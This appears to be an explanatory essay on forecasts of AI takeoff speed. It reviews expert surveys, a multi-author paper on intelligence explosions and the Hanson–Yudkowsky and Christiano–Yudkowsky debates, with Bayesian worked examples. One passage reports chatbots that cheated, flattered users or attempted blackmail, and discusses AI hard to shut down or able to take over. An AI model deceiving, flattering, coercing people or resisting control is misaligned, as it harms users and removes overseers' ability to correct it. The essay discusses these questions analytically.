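Researchers' views vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often thought it would require major breakthroughs. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself, but technical reasons to doubt explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

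Judging by the interviews, both groups may be biased. One academic said that people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers discuss it regularly and have seen AI improve first-hand, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take those jobs, and the companies have investors to impress. Including more company researchers would therefore make a survey more representative, but not necessarily more accurate.

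An older survey shows how much the answers can depend on which experts are surveyed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposted paper, describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median estimate was 90% among people at a conference on artificial general intelligence and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. The median estimates for within two years were 15% and 5%, respectively.

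The most recent poll is much less rigorous. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 when AI would become capable of recursive self-improvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought it already was, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years and 3% said never. The poll defined the term as AI helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. The answers can't be used to estimate how many researchers expect an intelligence explosion, because some may have counted today's coding agents as "helping" while others may have counted only AI that needs hardly any people.

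### The 22 authors of Chan et al.

The most prominent statement of expert opinion in 2026 was a paper rather than a survey. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, another pioneer of machine learning. Also among them are Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Tom Davidson; and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Another is Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also works for Anthropic and co-wrote the survey of growth models mentioned earlier.

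Chan and colleagues agree that AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and that this could cause an intelligence explosion. They want governments to prepare now by getting better information from companies, developing ways to slow or steer the process, and planning for its effects.

They did not give a probability or a date for an explosion. They described the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and accepted that bottlenecks such as a shortage of chips could hinder one. They also wrote that even AI better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Many of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey would agree.

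The paper also did not predict a single winner. It warned about concentrated power, but said that the spread of AI capabilities might help prevent it. Someone could sign the paper and still share Hanson's view that many competitors would advance together.

News coverage made the warning sound more immediate than it was in the paper. The headline of Olson (2026), *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, links the danger to the start of self-improvement, whereas the paper links it to the start of an intelligence explosion. On the broad definition, self-improvement has already begun at AI companies.

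The paper is good evidence that leading scientists, including senior people at the companies involved, take a fast takeoff seriously. It doesn't show how common their view is, since people who disagreed had no reason to sign. A joint paper contains only what all its authors will accept, so some may be much more worried than the text suggests and others less. Their expertise is strongest on how AI works, but someone can understand a technology very well and still misjudge how people will use it, as Hinton did when he said to stop training radiologists.

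### Who counts as an expert on takeoff?

No profession covers the whole subject. AI researchers know how companies train models, but few have studied how new technology spreads through an economy. Growth economists have studied that, but mostly for technologies that couldn't do research. Superforecasters have proven records, though mainly on geopolitical questions with much shorter time frames. Whether a lead in AI would let someone take control is partly a military and political question, and these surveys didn't specifically recruit military or political experts.

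People can also give inconsistent answers about their own field. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but not every occupation until 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. In the 2023 survey, researchers who gave the year in which high-level machine intelligence would become 50% likely put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the wording of a question changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million.

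Wording can matter even when everyone understands the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the institute's regular panel of experts, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. A median growth forecast of 2.5% doesn't show whether experts see a one in three chance of something that large. The two surveys had different participants, but anyone who read only the growth forecasts would probably think experts were ruling out a transformation.

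### Forecasts that went out of date

Forecasts of AI's abilities can go out of date quickly. The same panel expected that by the end of 2026, AI would reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a new model could complete tasks of just over three hours. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a difficult programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey ended.

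Some groups have been too cautious, but Epoch AI found that another group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Half of that group expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so their accuracy is a point in favour of people who expect rapid progress. However, predicting next year's test scores is much easier than predicting whether AI research will accelerate explosively.

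The growth forecasts are harder to check, and they may also be out of date. Karger and colleagues finished their survey in February 2026, and Anthropic estimates that AI has since taken on a much larger share of the company's research. That would give economists who doubted that AI could do research good reason to reconsider, but much less reason to those who expected capable AI and thought that factories, power stations and regulators would hold back growth.

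## How should an outsider weigh experts on a question that cannot be tested in advance?

A takeoff will happen at most once, so nobody can build up a record of forecasting takeoffs the way weather forecasters do by comparing thousands of forecasts with the next day's weather. An outsider has to rely on indirect methods, such as comparing AI with past events, judging the arguments, deferring to the experts in a field, and checking how people's other forecasts turned out.

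The two sides may also expect the same ordinary growth until takeoff begins. If so, another year of ordinary growth is almost no evidence for either side over the other.

### Does Yudkowsky's case make testable predictions?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. They argue that a theory that only makes predictions about future superintelligent AI is unfalsifiable in practice. They have a stake in the answer, because they co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics accuse them of endangering the world through their work.

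Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that AI will have alien goals. They point out that millions of people use chatbots every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained the chatbots to seem friendly, so friendly behaviour is poor evidence of the chatbots' goals. Barnett and colleagues answer that you could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office, who might be generous or planning to poison everyone.

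Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long middle range between AI too weak to resist control and AI strong enough to take over. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs in that range to make mistakes that people could notice and correct. This is a good argument if AI takes years to pass through the range, but a takeoff lasting weeks would leave little time to correct anything. So their argument also depends on a forecast of takeoff speed that nobody can test yet.

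Some readers of the essay defended Yudkowsky and Soares. One wrote that dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable AI, and that when researchers produce it in weaker systems, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. That is a fair point, but it applies to both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbots that cheated, flattered users or attempted blackmail as what their theory predicts. If this behaviour supports the theory, then good behaviour in today's AI has to count against it, at least a little.

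In a comment on Caplan's 2016 post, Yudkowsky said he would be shocked if an AI passed a strict version of the Turing test and ordinary life continued for another two years. In this version, the AI has to pass for human on any ability that someone can test in an hour's conversation.

He named three more in the comments on Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a February 2022 post. He thought each was more likely if Christiano was right:

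- working programmers earning $10 million a year
- the world economy doubling within four years at any time before the world ends
- someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model

Yudkowsky's view therefore does make predictions, but mostly about what won't happen, and each year in which those things don't happen adds very little support for it. Christiano ran into this problem when he offered to bet on economic growth. Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended, in which case he couldn't collect. Christiano suggested conceding early if the end looked close, for example if growth jumped from less than 10% one year to 50% the next.

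In 2008, Yudkowsky also argued that some startling forecasts aren't bold. In a post that he and Hanson reprint, he described a man who thought he had a fifty-fifty chance of winning a lottery because he would either win or not. Telling the man he won't win only corrects his mistake of giving one outcome far too much weight, though it may sound like a confident prediction. Yudkowsky called such a statement an "antiprediction".

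He applied the idea to takeoff speed. He thought an AI's explosive self-improvement would probably take either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential computing steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between them isn't very wide. On a 2008 processor, those limits are about six days and 160 years. He concluded that takeoff would probably last less than a week or more than a century, though he called this version of the argument naive.

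The conclusion depends on what scale we use. Yudkowsky mentioned an exponential scale running from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, about 61 powers of ten. The range from six days to 160 years covers only four of them, or 7%. If the scale started at one second, the same range would cover about 23%. AI development depends on training runs, chip factories and people, all of which take days to decades, so we have good reason to give that range much more weight than either scale does.

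### Which past events should we compare AI with?

The debate over Hanson's outside view turned into "reference class tennis", with each side comparing AI to a different class of things. Scott Alexander mocked this by joking that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, or fast because it is dangerous like a tiger.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that we can't choose a comparison without first thinking about causes. Suppose someone asks whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity. The explosion would damage the economy within minutes, far faster than any past economic transition, but nobody would use the history of economic growth to answer the question. We know this history is irrelevant only because we already understand roughly what bombs do.

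Someone who appears to be Hanson replied in the comments that the critic called Hanson's use of historical trends arbitrary but offered no other way to estimate rates. This is a good answer. The bomb example is convincing because physicists have a well-tested theory of explosions, but nobody has an equally good theory of how minds improve themselves. We have to rely more on rough comparisons when our causal model is worse.

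Those comparisons may still tell us little. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that earlier waves of excitement about AI, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, had also begun with impressive demonstrations. None of them led to human-level AI. A simple rule for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would give the current wave a one in five chance of getting there. Three failures are therefore too few to make us nearly certain that this wave will fail too. Hanson asked what evidence there was that this wave was different. By 2026 there was some evidence, because AI was doing a measurable share of AI research, which it hadn't done in any earlier wave.

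An outsider can at least check how much the answer depends on what AI is compared to. If the histories of farming, steam engines and computers all suggest that AI's gains would spread between competitors, that conclusion doesn't depend on which of the three is chosen. If only the origin of life suggests a single winner, someone who expects one needs to explain why AI is more like the origin of life than like the computer.

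### Can you judge the argument yourself?

You could instead break the argument into steps and estimate how likely each one is. One of Caplan's readers did this with the four statements that Yudkowsky had asked Caplan about. The reader gave each a 50% chance, multiplied the probabilities and concluded that there was only about a 6% chance of a problem.

The result depends heavily on small differences in confidence. At 80% for each statement, it would be 41%, and at 90% it would be 66%. Multiplying is correct only if each estimate assumes that the earlier statements are true. Anyone can also make a claim look unlikely by dividing it into more steps.

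Yudkowsky pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake. A lawyer who offers the jury three possible motives for a murder may sound less sure than a lawyer who offers one, but is more likely to have included the right one. Similarly, he argued that any one of three things could be enough for a fast takeoff: AI improving itself, small changes to a mind making it far more powerful, or an AI suddenly getting far more hardware.

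If these three were independent and each had a 20% chance of causing a fast takeoff, there would be a 49% chance that at least one did. But they aren't fully independent. For example, all three would be weaker if AI research depends mostly on slow experiments. If they all worked or failed together, the chance would still be 20%.

An outsider can usually judge the steps of an argument more reliably when someone has since checked them. You don't need to understand how a transformer works to see that distillation has weakened Yudkowsky's 2008 claim about AIs sharing what they learn. Alexander thought Yudkowsky might also argue that no AI could do much of the work of important AI research until it could do all of it, which we can now check. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research is evidence against that, though leading a task isn't the same as making a breakthrough. We can't tell from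 either result whether the later stages of takeoff will be fast.

### When should you defer to a field?

Hanson thought most readers of the 2008 debate couldn't judge which model of growth was better. He wrote that thousands of specialists had spent decades checking such models, so they were in the best position to judge. Yudkowsky answered that everything these specialists had studied involved humans. He wanted to know which parts of the models they had checked, and against what evidence. Even then, he said, he wouldn't necessarily trust them, because their profession had never required them to think about anything that wasn't human.

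Hanson and Yudkowsky tried to find a referee, and Hanson suggested Garrett Jones, a colleague who studies intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky was interested but first asked whether Hanson had already discussed the question with Jones. He explained that he avoided citing one AI researcher in support of his own views because he had already discussed them with that researcher. The same precaution is sensible for outsiders, because ten experts who all learned an argument from the same person provide much less evidence than ten who reached it separately.

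Yudkowsky's objection to the growth models is strongest late in a takeoff, when AI might be doing nearly all the research, and weaker early on, when people still have to build power stations, approve products and reorganise their companies. Economists have studied those delays for a long time, so an outsider could reasonably defer to them on how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but much less on how quickly AI will improve.

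Deferring to a field also means changing your mind when the field does. Hanson told AI Impacts that people with long experience of AI research were the best source on how close human-level AI was. He said he would be very surprised if any of them said "We're almost there". By 2026, Hinton, Bengio and other leading researchers were warning that AI was on track to do most AI research within a few years. They could be wrong, but someone who followed Hanson's advice in 2019 should now expect powerful AI much sooner than they did then.

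Hanson didn't follow the experts completely even in 2019. Many researchers said human-level AI was 40 or 50 years away, but he doubted them because they gave much later dates when asked when most people would lose their jobs. The same inconsistency still appears in recent surveys. It is a good reason to distrust the exact dates, but it doesn't show that the later date is right.

He also suggested asking people who worry about AI how many of those who agree with them share their reasons. Suppose ten experts expect a fast takeoff, each for a different reason, and each rejects the other nine reasons. Each argument then has only one supporter, so the experts' agreement is weaker support than it looks, unless they also have good records on similar questions.

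### How have the forecasters done?

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that newcomers know about Yudkowsky's successes but not his failures. It says that over his career he has held a series of dramatic beliefs about technology that now seem overconfident. Yudkowsky has said that events since his 2008 debate with Hanson have supported his views more than Hanson's.

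*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tries to score that debate, but scoring it fairly is hard because neither man was writing forecasts for someone else to score. One of the paper's readers objected that it interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson wouldn't have agreed with. Forecasts with a clear subject and a date are easier to score. These four come closest, though two are still vague.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 | What it mainly tests |
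|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2016: ordinary life won't continue for two years after AI passes a strict Turing test | Unresolved | Takeoff speed |
| Caplan, 2016: doubtful that self-driving cars will arrive within ten years | Partly wrong | Timing of one technology |
| Hanson, 2019: human-level AI is at least a century away | Unresolved, but looks too late | Timing |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021: AI has an 8% or at least a 16% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 | It won gold, so Yudkowsky did better | Timing |

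Yudkowsky said that if an AI passes a strict Turing test and "life as we know it is still continuing 2 years later, I'm pretty shocked". Chatbots can pass for human in short conversations with ordinary people, but fooling an expert who has an hour to test every human ability is much harder, and no AI seems to have done it. If one did so tomorrow, this forecast couldn't fail until December 2028. But Yudkowsky also said he would be surprised if AI passed such a test at all before the world ended, and that prediction would fail immediately.

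This is the only one of the four that directly tests takeoff speed. It would be much more useful if he and his critics agreed on who would run the test and what would count as passing.

Caplan gave no probability when he said "I'll be grateful if we have self-driving cars", though he sounded doubtful. Before the ten years were up, Waymo was selling rides in driverless cars in several American cities, but people still couldn't buy a car that would drive itself everywhere. He was too pessimistic if robotaxis count, but about right if he meant cars that families could own.

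Either way, the result doesn't help us choose between Caplan and Yudkowsky, because both expected self-driving cars to take a long time, though for different reasons. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car, because regulators can delay cars but not a rogue AI.

The summary of Hanson's AI Impacts interview says he thinks human-level AI is "at least a century, perhaps multiple centuries away". Only seven years have passed, and AI still can't do everything people can, so he could still be right. But AI has progressed far faster since 2019 than his forecast implied.

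Hanson based his forecast of when human-level AI would arrive partly on his view that progress comes in small steps. If it arrived in one unpredictable jump and the average wait were 200 years, the chance of it arriving in any given year would be about 0.5%. If progress came in small steps and we were only halfway there, the chance of it arriving in the next five years would be close to zero. An early arrival would show that he had misjudged either how far off human-level AI was or how large the steps were. If it came through many small advances that happened faster than he expected, he would have been wrong about the date but still right that progress comes in small steps.

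Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google both reached the gold medal standard. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the company's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Christiano had confirmed beforehand, in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that the 2025 contest would decide the bet, and he later accepted that gold had been won.

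Yudkowsky deserves credit for giving the event twice the probability that Christiano did, but at 16% he still thought it would probably not happen. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* reports that both companies' models scored 35 out of 42 and failed only on problem 6, so Christiano did well on that forecast. But models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got perfect scores the following July, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026).

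Some older claims that are easier to judge also give a mixed picture, because Hanson and Yudkowsky were each wrong about something that mattered to his argument. In 2008, Hanson expected AI that could use Cyc, a hand-written database of common-sense facts, well before AI that could use ordinary human writing. Language models proved him wrong. Yudkowsky expected that real AI would probably come from a small group, but so far it has come from a large industry.

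Someone who correctly predicts when AI will become powerful may still be wrong about how fast takeoff will be. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that how long takeoff lasts has little to do with when it starts. He also said that nobody has good knowledge of the date, though he seemed to be planning for between 8 and 40 years. He has been more right than Hanson about how soon AI would become powerful. That is a reason to take his other views about AI seriously, but it is only weak evidence that one project will get far ahead of the rest in a few weeks.

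### How much should one observation change your mind?

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, and you then observe something that is three times as likely if one is coming as if one isn't. Imagine 100 possible worlds, where a fast takeoff is coming in 20 and not in the other 80. If you would observe this in 60% of the fast worlds and 20% of the others, you would observe it in 12 fast worlds and 16 others. Your world is one of those 28, so the chance of a fast takeoff is now 12 ÷ 28, or about 43%.

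The general rule is

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the observation is if a fast takeoff is coming

Here the old odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 4. The table shows how much the result depends on each input.

| Starting probability | Observation a third as likely | Equally likely | 3 times as likely | 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
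| 20% | 8% | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

Agreeing on the likelihoods is harder than doing the arithmetic. Two people who both start at 20% could see the same news and end up at 8% and 43%, because they disagree about which future the news fits better. They can't settle this by counting past takeoffs, so they must rely on the theories they were already arguing about.

The Olympiad bet is a good example. Christiano wrote beforehand that losing might move him from a 30% to a 50% chance of a hard takeoff, which implies he thought an AI gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming. But he also listed reasons why the bet was weak evidence about the main dispute. Companies had invested little in theorem proving, so a sudden success there wouldn't show that progress is sudden in fields where many companies compete. One commenter believed that most people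 working in deep learning would have given AI more than a 16% chance of gold, and many of them didn't expect a hard takeoff. Someone who thought gold was about equally likely with or without a hard takeoff should not change their view because of the result. After the bet was over, another reader wrote that they had lost track of the original disagreement.

Dividing the future into "fast" and "not fast" can also hide what the evidence supports. Suppose you see a year in which AI clearly speeds up AI research. These made-up numbers show what might happen if you consider three possible futures:

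| Possible future | Before | Chance of seeing such a year first | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress never sustains its own acceleration | 60% | 20% | 31% |
| It accelerates over several years, in many companies | 30% | 80% | 62% |
| One project takes off suddenly | 10% | 30% | 8% |

The observation makes some kind of acceleration much more likely but a sudden takeoff by one project slightly less likely. Someone who expected foom and someone who agreed with Christiano could both feel vindicated by the news, but only the second would have a good reason. Different likelihoods could reverse this result. For example, if you thought there was a 90% chance of seeing such a year before a sudden takeoff, the probability of a sudden takeoff by one project would rise from 10% to 20%.

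### Why didn't Hanson and Yudkowsky agree?

In theory, the people in this dispute should have come to agree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't knowingly disagree if they reason perfectly, would believe the same things given the same information, and know each other's opinions. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson 2004), quoted by Econlib, explains that another person's opinion sums up everything they know, so hearing it can be as good as seeing their evidence. The paper thanks Caplan and Yudkowsky for their comments, so Hanson, Caplan and Yudkowsky all knew of the theorem years before the 2008 debate.

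A coin toss illustrates how people with different evidence should come to agree. Suppose your evidence makes you 80% sure that a fair coin landed heads, which means it favours heads by 4 to 1. You tell a colleague, who has separate evidence. After taking yours fully into account, they put the chance of heads at only 25%. Their own evidence must therefore favour tails by 12 to 1. You should adopt their answer, because it reflects both sets of evidence.

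But suppose you know that your colleague thinks you overrate your evidence and counts it as only 2 to 1. Then their own evidence favours tails by just 6 to 1. If you still trust your 4 to 1, you should put the chance of heads at 40%, while they put it at 25%. You have both used all the evidence, but you disagree about how well you judged yours.

Near the end of the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky listed three reasons people might give for continuing to disagree: the other person makes clearly wrong arguments, hasn't taken mine into account, or trusts their own judgement too much. He warned that creationists give all three for disagreeing with scientists. The reasons can be true, but an outsider shouldn't be impressed just because someone gives them.

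The philosopher David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, takes a more hopeful view. People have limited evidence and don't always respond to it well, so being rational includes allowing for those mistakes. Learning that an informed person disagrees with you is a chance to find a mistake of your own.

Hanson and Yudkowsky each thought the other was using the wrong kind of model. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes", agents much like humans but cheaper and more numerous. He wanted to know what would happen when someone opened the boxes and redesigned the minds inside. Hanson replied that every economic model leaves out most details, and that the useful question is which omissions would mislead us most. By December 2008, Yudkowsky said he and Hanson both felt burned by the conversation, and he doubted they would finish it.

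Yudkowsky and Hanson had come closer to identifying their disagreement than this suggests. When Yudkowsky objected that AIs could expand and redesign their own brains, Hanson answered that his models could include this as trade in improved "mind parts". He wrote that they had been debating how easy it is to improve those parts and how much the improvements raise a mind's productivity. Researchers have since begun to measure something very similar, the returns to AI research.

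### Can people find a test they agree on in advance?

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main dispute. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2021 conversation looking for one. Neither expected to persuade the other that day, so they tried to find predictions about the next five years that they disagreed on. It took them another three months to settle on the Olympiad.

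The conversation changed its audience's views more than Christiano's or Yudkowsky's. Alexander reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus lowered their estimate of the chance of Christiano's slow takeoff by about four percentage points, to 69%. In an informal survey, where 1 meant strongly agreeing with Christiano and 9 meant strongly agreeing with Yudkowsky, the median rose from 5 to 7. Neither change is evidence about takeoff itself, because the audience heard arguments rather than new facts about AI.

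Some cruxes fail because people use the same word for different things. A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson's estimate of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%, but notes that many people would regard Hanson's idea of a good future as doom. A world in which AIs replaced humans and settled the stars might count as success under one definition but not another. Before comparing two probabilities, an outsider should check that they refer to the same event.

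In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more formal search for cruxes. It asked 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to even one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

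The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity in that time, such as a major fall in population, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore seems to have been about how quickly AI would become powerful and how much time people would have to respond.
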